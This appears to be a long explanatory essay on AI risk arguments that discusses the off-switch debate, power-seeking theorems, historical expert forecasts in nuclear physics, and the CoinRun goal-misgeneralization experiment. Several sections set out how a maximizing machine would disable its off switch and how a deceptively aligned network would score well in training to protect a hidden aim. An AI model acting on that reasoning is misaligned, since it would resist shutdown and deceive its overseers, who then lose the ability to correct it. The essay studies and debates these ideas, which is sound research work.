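In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom conflated: that some things, such as staying in operation, would help with a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The first can be true without the second. Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Whether an agent pursues something useful depends on what it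 would have to give up, which is easy to calculate in the case of an off switch.

### The off switch in numbers

Suppose that finishing a task is worth 1 to a machine and that failing to finish is worth 0. There is a 0.10 chance that someone will switch the machine off first. Disabling the switch would guarantee that it finishes but costs 0.02, perhaps in lost time. A pure maximizer, meaning a machine that always takes the action with the highest expected value, compares:

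leave the switch alone: 0.90 × 1 = 0.90

disable the switch: 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

It disables the switch, and no term for survival appears anywhere in the sum. Now suppose that the designers subtract a penalty, *k*, whenever the machine disables its switch. The second option is then worth 0.98 − *k*, so the answer changes once *k* is greater than 0.08. In general, if *p* is the chance of a shutdown, *V* the value of the task and *c* the cost of disabling the switch, the machine disables it when

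*p* × *V* > *c* + *k*

Changing one number at a time shows how much depends on the circumstances.

| Case | Leave the switch | Disable it (no penalty) | Penalty that changes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.90 | 0.98 | more than 0.08 |
| Shutdown chance of 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | none needed |
| Shutdown chance of 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | more than 0.48 |
| Task worth 10 | 9.00 | 9.98 | more than 0.98 |
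| Original, but people notice the tampering only half the time | 0.90 | 0.98 | more than 0.16 |

The case with a shutdown chance of 0.01 counts against Russell's phrase "however small". His robot presses the button at any level of risk only because it loses nothing by doing so. If pressing the button has a downside, a small enough risk is not worth acting on.

Most of the other cases weaken LeCun's argument. He is right that a simple term in the objective can reverse the decision, and here the term can be tiny. But the size required depends on the stakes, and a penalty of 0.10 that is ample for coffee is much too small for a task worth ten times as much. The penalty also covers only what the designers thought to penalize. A machine penalized for cutting the wire to its switch might still lock the door to the room. Richard Mallah, another participant in the debate, objected that there are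 too many such caveats to write each one into an objective.

Zador's point about retaliation can be included in the same calculation. If an attempt to disable the switch has a chance *r* of failing and ending the task, disabling is worth 0.98 − *r*, so a risk of more than 8 percent is enough to deter the machine. This is less reassuring for skilled machines, because *r* shrinks as a machine gets better at disabling the switch.

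Russell's own remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives and to make them uncertain about what people want. A change to the example shows why this might work. Suppose the machine believes that people would switch it off only if finishing the task would do harm, and that finishing in those cases is worth −1. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.90, but disabling it is now worth 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.02, or 0.78, so the machine leaves the switch alone even without a penalty. The difficulty is then to train a machine that really does treat a shutdown as a sign that it was about to do something wrong.

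All of these sums make three assumptions about the machine, in addition to its being a maximizer:

- **It has a stable goal.** The machine must go on valuing the finished task for long enough to make the plan and carry it out. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Whether trained networks acquire stable goals at all is a matter for experiment.
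- **It knows about the switch.** The machine must represent the fact that people can switch it off and that this would leave the task undone.
- **It has the option to act.** Some action available to the machine must affect the switch. Good sandboxes remove that option, and for this reason LeCun's complaint about leaky ones has real force.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The worked example concerns one goal and one switch. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to establish more generally what optimal behaviour usually looks like when nobody has specified the goal. They cited LeCun and Zador's essay as an example of the view that worries about machines seeking power come from treating machines like people.

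A simplified case shows how their counting works. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of four places, one of which is "off", and maximizes only its long-run reward. The places carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and "off" has the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, an optimal agent avoids it. With a thousand places, "off" would be the best in only one in a thousand of the possible orders.

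The theorems extend this to much more complex environments. If the possible futures from one choice contain a copy of those from another, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. In Pac-Man, for instance, one direction leads straight to a ghost and ends the game, while the others leave thousands of possible endings open. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to die immediately, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's scoring.

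Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it as

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's position, *V*\* is the most reward it could collect from there on, and *R* is the reward for where it already is, which it cannot affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. The average is over many possible reward functions. If each place has a random reward between 0 and 1, a switched-off agent gets only one draw, and its power is 1/2. An agent that can stay in either of two places can choose the better of two draws, and its power is 2/3.

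Power in this sense is very different from ruling over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else. Their proofs cover only optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and they acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal in complex environments.

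*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxed the requirement of optimality. Its results cover many kinds of decision procedure, provided that changing a procedure's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. But a large condition remains, because the prediction about trained systems in Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies only insofar as they optimize the reward function used in their training.

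LeCun had pointed to this gap during the 2019 exchange, when he told Russell that developers train AI systems in advance to meet an objective, and that the systems then carry out the task without regard to that objective. A network that has learned habits from rewards is not necessarily calculating how to earn more rewards. LeCun also said that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous. That claim has dated much faster than his point about training now that agents are on sale, though these agents do not necessarily maximize anything.

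### Thorstad's and Gallow's objections

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) had already raised five of Thorstad's challenges to the theorems, and his 2026 paper makes three. He first argues that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs agents that seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent whose goal is to save the whales could put itself in the best possible position to do so.

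He next objects with a thought experiment in which designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In the simplified case above, adding 96 dream states to the original four places would put the highest reward in Dreamland in 96 percent of the possible orders. The theorems would then predict that most agents go to Dreamland and stay there. If that is right, designers have an easy solution to the problem. But anyone who replies that a sensible agent would see Dreamland as another form of shutdown has given up the method of counting states, and with it the original result.

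Thorstad's remaining objection is that shuffled rewards are little evidence of what a particular agent would do. He would help an old lady across the street and would not rob her. Being able to swap the values he puts on those outcomes does not show that he could easily have become a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might have done does not make him more dangerous. Training, like upbringing, favours some values over others. Turner and colleagues had partly allowed for this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some of the shuffled versions may be more likely than others.

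These objections seriously weaken the counting argument but don't affect the coffee robot example. Russell specified a goal, a switch and a means of disabling it, then worked out the best plan, rather than picking a goal at random and counting the alternatives. Thorstad's point that agents usually have several goals is a more relevant objection to Russell. Money would help Thorstad, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly suggest that an AI could want some power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction, just as a state may seek power without obliterating its rivals. In the worked example, these other values act as a large *k*.

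Whether trained systems have such values is harder to establish. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a modern language model need not interpret an instruction as literally as a coffee robot would. But it is one conversation with one model, and a good answer in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools and a task to finish.

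Gallow tests the convergence thesis. He imagines an ideally rational superintelligence, Sia, whose desires people know nothing about, and treats her desires as a random sample from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia's desires are as likely to favour one as the other, even if one of them is to stay alive. He does find biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more options later. The last agrees in spirit with Turner and colleagues. But he finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement, and concludes that the thesis gives at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

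This is a useful correction to the view that danger follows from rationality alone. It is less informative about the systems that companies build, because nobody selects their goals at random. Gallow concedes that training Sia for a particular task may well make her desire to perform it. If the task is known and somebody may interrupt it, Russell's calculation applies again. Gallow's counterexample is a machine asked to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no need to hoard resources or improve its mind, but nobody in the example is trying to switch it off.

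### Which parts of the argument survive

LeCun and Zador are right that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and nothing in Russell's reply contradicts them. But their confidence that robots will stay under human command needs further support, because a machine can resist correction without wishing to dominate anyone. For the same reason, denying that software has a will does not help much. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, made that denial after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. She said that deceptive or self-preserving behaviour is evidence about a developer's testing and safeguards, not about "an emergent will by the software", according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. Russell could agree, since the robot in his argument has no will either.

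Russell's calculation also holds for a machine that steadily pursues an unfinished task, knows about its off switch and can easily disable it. Such a machine has a reason to disable the switch unless something else in its objective outweighs that reason. He went too far when he told Vanity Fair that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself, since a machine whose only goal is to shut down does not. The theorems do not prove that stronger claim. On his site TurnTrout, Turner later wrote in a review of the debate that both sides should have been arguing about how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to seek it. Reasoning about ideal agents cannot establish that probability for trained networks.

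By the end, LeCun and Russell's remaining disagreement was about correcting mistakes. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. He saw this as the ordinary way people repair a bad objective, much as engineers corrected the design of jetliners after early ones lost wings. Russell took it as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, worried that as systems become more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react. LeCun's method works for as long as people can change the faulty objective, as they could at Facebook, where the software had no way to resist the change.

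## When experts saw no route: Rutherford in 1933 and the bomb calculation of the 1940s

In the 1930s and 1940s, nuclear physicists faced two questions much like the one about neural networks. The first was whether anyone could get useful energy out of atoms. Several leading experts said no, and they were wrong, though less foolish than people usually suppose. The later question was whether an atomic bomb might ignite the air. Several leading experts correctly said no, and this time they had done a calculation.

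### What Rutherford said

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, was the world's leading nuclear physicist in 1933. He spoke in Leicester on 11 September that year, according to Today in Science History. Newspapers quoted him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The remark is now a common example of an expert failing to foresee what would happen.

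Reports of Rutherford's exact words differ. In the London Times version, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces, he said that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version that limits the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". With those qualifiers, his claim is the same kind as Richard Socher's "no credible research path, currently".

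"This way" referred to a particle accelerator that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built in Rutherford's laboratory. It fired protons at lithium, and each proton that split a nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts of energy. But only about one proton in 100 million did so. If each proton carried one million electronvolts, the machine used 100 trillion electronvolts to release 17 million, about six million times more than it produced. Rutherford was right about that method, and his judgment still holds. Backreaction compares the method to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

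Rutherford was more careful elsewhere. Around 1930 he suggested to the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. In a 1936 lecture he said that the neutron, a particle with no electric charge, opened up "new possibilities" if someone could find a way to produce slow neutrons in quantity using little energy.

The historian John Jenkin argues, according to Backreaction, that Rutherford suspected neutrons could release the energy and deliberately played the idea down to postpone a terrible weapon. If so, the moonshine remark is no evidence of what he could foresee. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* gives this theory some support, noting that he feared the energy might be released before people had learned to live in peace. But he also told a friend that he slept soundly, because if atoms could disintegrate in that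 way, it would have happened long ago on so old a planet. Badash and colleagues think irritation with wild speculation probably prompted the remark, and that seems the likelier explanation. Rutherford was right about the one method he was judging, but his remark sounded as if it applied to atomic energy in general.

### How Szilard got round the obstacle

The remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin for London after Hitler came to power. With an accelerator, the experimenter has to pay for every shot. Szilard realised that if a nucleus gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the experimenter would have to pay only for the first:

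1 → 2 → 4 → 8 → … → 2⁸⁰ ≈ 10²⁴

After 80 doublings there would be about as many neutrons as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The accelerator was still as inefficient as before, but with Szilard's chain reaction that no longer mattered. He filed his first patent application in the spring of 1934 and later assigned the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

Szilard's route was incomplete because he did not know which element would behave like this. He wrongly believed that beryllium would. He also proposed a version with charged particles to Rutherford, who knew it could not work. "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office," Szilard told a friend. By the last days of 1938 he had ruled out indium too, and he asked the Admiralty to withdraw his patent.

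That same month, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The uranium nuclei had split, a process now called fission. When the news reached Szilard a few weeks later, he cabled London to disregard his letter.

By then, physicists had been splitting uranium for several years without knowing it. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had fired neutrons at uranium in the mid-1930s and thought the resulting radioactivity came from new elements heavier than uranium. Laboratories in Berlin and Paris spent years trying to identify these supposed elements. When Otto Frisch explained fission to Niels Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Three years earlier, he had said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote practical nuclear energy seemed.

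Fermi's group were excellent physicists, but they missed the route in their own experiments because they were looking for something else. Fermi ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. Developers who see no route from neural networks to hostile goals could also be missing one.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, about eight physicists were meeting in Berkeley to discuss atomic bombs when Edward Teller asked what an explosion would do to the surrounding air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb's heat made enough nuclei fuse, the energy they released might make neighbouring nuclei fuse, and so on through the whole atmosphere. Teller had described a specific way this could happen, so his colleagues could check whether it was possible.

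Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, recalled in a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus that "from the first minute" he did not believe a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He still did the calculations, and told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and that Emil Konopinski later did much better calculations. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists knew that ignition was impossible by the first bomb test, in July 1945.

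Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the reasoning in a secret report the following year. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how it works. A fire in the air can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. Hot air loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays, which escape through the transparent air around it. The three physicists therefore calculated

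safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

If this number stays above 1, the fire goes out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the report used assumptions that overstated the danger wherever the facts were uncertain. In its most pessimistic version, any two nuclei that touched would react, and every reaction would release as much energy as the most likely dangerous one could. Even then, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature.

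Konopinski, Teller and Marvin also estimated that, to start such a fire, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air at least 57 metres in radius. By their figures, bringing that much air to the most worrying temperature would take more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even if all of it split and no energy was wasted. The bomb in the first test contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

The 1946 report acknowledged limits to its result. The safety factor shrank as the temperature rose, and the conclusion did not extend to bombs vastly more powerful than those then planned. The report also allowed that some less simple kind of burning might exist, and it called further work "highly desirable" because so little of the argument rested on experiment. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates. Wiescher and Langanke write that nitrogen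 turned out to fuse even less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

Some of the people involved never agreed on how to express their confidence. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had put the odds of catastrophe at slightly less than one in three million. Bethe replied that she had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was "no chance whatever".

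Calculations can also be wrong. When news of fission reached Berkeley in 1939, Robert Oppenheimer offered a proof that it was impossible, based on the energy barriers that hold nuclei together. A few hours later he saw the signals from splitting uranium on a colleague's oscilloscope. Within minutes he suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs. The ignition study was more trustworthy because it was designed to overstate the danger and because other scientists later measured what it had assumed.

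AI developers cannot simply copy the ignition study. The physicists knew which nuclei air contains and what forces act between them, and they could cover every temperature with a single comparison of energy gained and lost. No comparable quantity exists for the goals that a neural network might learn. But developers can propose a specific route to hostile goals, as Teller proposed one to ignition, and test trained models for it.

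### Yudkowsky on difficult tools

In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, used Rutherford's remark to explain why experts misjudge what is coming. He wrote that when heads of AI laboratories defended forecasts that artificial general intelligence was decades away, they usually said that they did not know how to build it with current techniques, that current systems took exhausting work to get right, and that those systems looked stupid to anyone who used them every day.

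Yudkowsky replied that work at the frontier always feels difficult, because nobody pays leading engineers to do what has become easy. He guessed that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. The work therefore feels about equally hard until very near a breakthrough, so its difficulty cannot show how far off the breakthrough is. He suggested that Rutherford was in a similar position, since physicists in 1933 had to split atoms by laborious bombardment. Yudkowsky also cited Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew.

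Yudkowsky once spoke to a conference panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that general intelligence was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions. One was that programs would not reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences in which common sense determines what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50 to 60 percent. The prediction seems to have held, but only narrowly, as language models reached about 90 percent in 2019. Yudkowsky's point was that the researchers were less sure about the next two years than they had sounded about the coming decades.

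The same reasoning applies to hostile goals. A developer who struggles to get an agent to complete a simple task may find it absurd that such a program could work against anyone, but that impression comes from working with today's programs. Yudkowsky's argument takes away this reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that there is cause for alarm. He acknowledged that people had also said "fifty years" when a development really was fifty years away.

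### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio once thought, as Ng did, that human-level AI was a long way off. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines were 30 to 50 years or more from becoming smarter than people, but no longer thought so.

In interviews that month he gave two main reasons. GPT-4 knew far more than any one person, although it had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, so he thought its way of learning might be better. Identical copies of a network can also share what each has learned by exchanging their weights, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words. He also described the instrumental route, arguing that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon discover that more control helps with almost everything else.

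Bengio told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he had revised his estimate for human-level AI from decades or even centuries to a few years or decades. He had already worried about badly chosen objectives during the 2019 exchange between LeCun and Russell, so he mainly changed his view of how soon they would matter. He has since written that he had known the arguments about catastrophic risk for years without taking them seriously enough, partly because it is hard to accept that one's own work could do great harm.

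The new systems' abilities surprised both men, much as Yudkowsky's argument would predict, and they concluded that an old worry had become urgent. Neither said that he had found a hostile goal in a network. Their change of mind carries some weight because it went against their life's work, but LeCun saw the same systems and did not change his mind.

### Doubts that proved right

Famous mistakes can make experts look foolish because people remember Rutherford and Wilbur Wright, whom events contradicted, and forget the many experts who doubted something that never happened. The history by Badash and colleagues helps correct this because it covers forty years of hopes and fears about atomic energy, including those that came to nothing. Sceptics were right to doubt three ideas from that period. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycle lamps. Newspapers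 claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. In 1933 a Berlin physicist hoped to smash atoms with lightning tapped on a Swiss mountain.

The doubts of the physicists themselves had mixed results:

| Who doubted | What they doubted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rutherford, 1933 | Getting power by firing protons at nuclei | Right |
| Rutherford, on Szilard's visit | A chain reaction of charged particles | Right |
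| Bohr, 1936 | Any practical use of nuclear energy | Wrong |
| Oppenheimer, 1939 | That uranium nuclei could split | Wrong within hours |
| Frisch, 1939 | A chain reaction in uranium | Wrong |
| Bethe, 1942 | That a bomb could ignite the atmosphere | Right |

Frisch reasoned that if uranium could sustain a chain reaction, no uranium deposits would be left in the ground, which is close to Rutherford's argument about the old planet. But natural uranium ore is a poor guide to what engineers can do with purified, carefully arranged materials.

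Six cases from one field, all told by people who knew the outcome, can't establish how often experts are wrong, but they do suggest that it is safer to doubt a particular method than a whole goal. All three doubts that proved right were about one specific process, although the cases of Oppenheimer and Frisch show that such doubts can also be wrong. A developer who says that the spam filter she ships will never become hostile is in Rutherford's position, because she knows one machine in detail, but she moves to Bohr's position if she says the same of all neural networks.

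### What seeing no route is worth

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the search. Suppose that, before anyone looks, there is a 30% chance that a route from neural networks to hostile goals exists. Suppose too that developers would miss an existing route 80% of the time, and that they never report one that isn't there. If they then see none, the chance that one exists is

(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) = 0.24 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 26%

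Their failure to see a route has barely changed anything. If a systematic search would miss a route only 10% of the time, the result is very different:

(0.30 × 0.10) ÷ (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70) = 0.03 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 4%

The starting figure matters as well.

| Chance before looking | After a search that misses 80% | After a search that misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 26% | 4% |
| 60% | 55% | 13% |

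Someone who starts with a 5% estimate of the risk and hardly looks for a route ends up at 4%, the same figure as someone who starts at 30% and searches well without finding one. So when two people both call the risk small, one may be relying on a careful search and the other mostly on an initial assumption.

Thousands of developers could all miss the same route, because people who read the same kind of code, run the same tests and share the same training tend to miss the same things. If ten developers each had an independent 80% chance of missing a route, all ten would miss it only about 11% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times), which would be nearly as good as the systematic search. But if they all look in the same place, ten developers are no more likely to find the route than one.

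Everyday development work looks much more like the 80% case. Engineers check whether the product works, whether the loss is falling and which outputs customers complain about. A network that had learned a wrong goal could pass all these checks as long as that goal and the intended one led to the same behaviour. Millions of users also act as a broad, unplanned search, and they probably catch many crude failures. But they cannot catch a failure that will appear only in more capable systems, so the miss rate for such a failure today is 100% and the 30% stays at 30%.

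Safety researchers who deliberately test models for hidden goals come closer to a systematic search, but nobody knows whether they would miss 10% of such goals or 60%. They can begin to find out by planting a goal in a network and checking whether they can detect it, as Anthropic did when it trained a variant of Claude to exploit its graders' biases. Researchers who can find planted goals might still miss one that arose by accident, since the people who plant a goal at least know there is something to find.

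## A game-playing network that learned the wrong goal: the CoinRun experiment

The best-known example of a neural network learning a goal that nobody gave it comes from a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to collect a coin and found that it had learned to run to the right instead. They presented this as the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralization, in which a network keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin example to explain how AI systems become misaligned.

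### The game and the result

*CoinRun* is a platform game, like a much simpler Sonic. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left, must avoid obstacles that kill it on contact, and earns a reward only by reaching the coin at the far right.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a reward of 10 for each coin. The network received only the pixels on the screen. Because the levels differed so much, it could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves and had to learn to jump gaps and dodge enemies. But in every level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

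The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

A later repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), gives exact rates. After the same amount of training, the agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the levels where the coin's position was random, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. An agent moving right often runs into the coin by accident, and the difference of 3.63 percentage points could simply reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, a reader would probably conclude that the agent was trying to get the coin but often failing.

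Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or just heading right. They made the end wall passable, and the agent went straight through and kept going in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. The network had one part that chose moves and another that estimated how much reward was still to come. That estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on it. The two parts had therefore learned different wrong targets, the first moving right and the second reaching the wall.

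Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares how well a path fits an agent heading for a destination with how well it fits one that has a fixed response to whatever is in front of it. In a small grid world, they constructed paths that led competently to the wrong square, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that these were goal-directed. It gave 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. They did not apply the test to *CoinRun* because the calculation becomes unmanageable in large environments.

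### Why the score did not separate the two goals

In the original levels, an agent that sought the coin and an agent that sought the right-hand end would have earned the same score:

| What the agent seeks | Coin at the end (training) | Coin elsewhere (test) |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | Reaches the coin, scores 10 | Reaches the coin, scores 10 |
| The right-hand end | Reaches the coin, scores 10 | Runs to the end, scores 0 unless it hits the coin on the way |

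The reward was correct in every training level but gave no information about which goal to prefer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general definition, under which a training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if the same behaviour is optimal for both in every training situation. Training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the unintended objective elsewhere. Which objective the agent learns depends on something other than the reward.

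Langosco and colleagues expect networks to be more likely to learn stand-ins for the real goal that depend on simpler features or are satisfied more often along the way. In CoinRun, moving right is presumably easier to learn than recognising a small coin, and it leads to the same action as seeking the coin at nearly every moment of a training level.

In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, although nothing in its training indicated whether the goal was to reach yellow objects or lines.

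### Networks that search for a way to reach a goal

The *CoinRun* agent may have no representation of a goal, only many learned reactions that together make it run right. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is about a different kind of network, one that does its own optimizing. The paper distinguishes what people have optimized a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. A network could search by generating possible plans, predicting their results and choosing the plan that scores best by some measure stored in its weights.

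Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for "below"). Programmers write the measure that training uses to score the network, but they don't write the network's internal measure, and training keeps any internal measure that produces good scores. The paper's example is a maze in which every door is red. A network that searches for doors and one that searches for red things would perform equally well there. If the doors were blue and some other objects were red, the second network would plan a route to the wrong objects.

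The paper also describes a more worrying possibility, called deceptive alignment, in which the network has some other aim but models the training objective well enough to pursue it as a means to that aim. The network would reason roughly that training changes networks that score badly, and that a changed network might no longer pursue its current aim, so scoring well protects the aim while training lasts. Once training ends, or the network can tell that a situation is not part of training, it no longer has that reason to behave well.

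This requires much more than running to the right. The network would need an aim that extends beyond the current task, some knowledge that it is in training, and the ability to act on both. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and their agent was not hiding anything, since it behaved the same way before and after the coin moved. Hubinger and colleagues made a theoretical argument and acknowledged that very little was known about when training produces such networks.

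### The objection that the agent is harmless

A developer can fairly point out that running to the right hurts nobody. The game contains no people to work against and no off switch to disable, so none of the instrumental goals that worried Stuart Russell could arise. The CoinRun experiment shows that an unintended goal can arise without malice, but it is not an example of a hostile goal.

Still, the experiment disproves a claim behind many developers' reassurances, that a network will have only the goals people gave it. Langosco and colleagues rewarded their agent for collecting coins, but it learned to run to the right instead. Setting a goal is therefore harder than writing down the correct reward, which is a problem for LeCun and Zador's assumption that machine intelligence would serve whatever goals people set.

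A wrong goal would be dangerous only if it also conflicted with something people need and the system had enough skill and access to pursue it. Because the worst outcome in CoinRun is a missed coin, the experiment cannot test whether that would happen.

### Whether more varied training fixes the problem

Many engineers would respond to the *CoinRun* result by moving the coin around during training, and this works well. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and more randomness helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to find them anywhere.

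A rough calculation shows how little the score has to change. Suppose that both kinds of agent finish every ordinary level, and that one heading for the end hits a randomly placed coin 55 percent of the time. With random coins in 2 percent of levels, its average score is

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.5 = 9.91

An agent that seeks the coin scores 10. The gap was exactly zero before and is still less than 1 percent, but training can now act on it.

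The remedy was less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though this often misled it by then. In a game with keys and chests, where only opening chests earned a reward, an agent trained with too few keys kept collecting them even when it had more than it could use.

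Varying the training data also requires knowing what to vary. The coin's position is an obvious choice after the agent has run past the coin, but a large model's training data contains many regularities that nobody has listed. Developers can search for the important ones by training the agent on the situations where it falls furthest short of the best possible reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that this approach is promising in theory and in experiments, but that current versions cannot always prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal.

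None of this would necessarily help with deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned network that knew what its trainers wanted would go to the coin wherever they put it, so good results on varied levels would not distinguish it from one that had learned the intended goal. Whether such networks are likely is also disputed.

### The dispute over counting goals

According to one argument, training will probably produce a scheming network, meaning one that behaves well only as a strategy, because there are more possible networks of this kind than ones that behave well because they have the intended goal. A scheming network could have almost any long-term goal, whereas the other kind must have the intended goal or something close to it.

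Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) attacked this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* by applying it to ordinary arithmetic. Consider a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to fill in the answers it has not seen is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

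Almost all of these are nonsense. If training picked one at random, the network would almost certainly not learn to add, yet networks trained on this task do get new sums right. Bad networks are still possible. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training, starting from the same kind of network, reached 98.5 percent accuracy on new examples.

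Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possibilities can't show which one training will find, and they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. They also think that a network learns many reactions, each triggered by certain circumstances, and that "goal" is a name people give to the overall pattern rather than something stored in a slot inside the network. The passable-wall experiment fits this view fairly well, since the two halves of the agent did not share a target.

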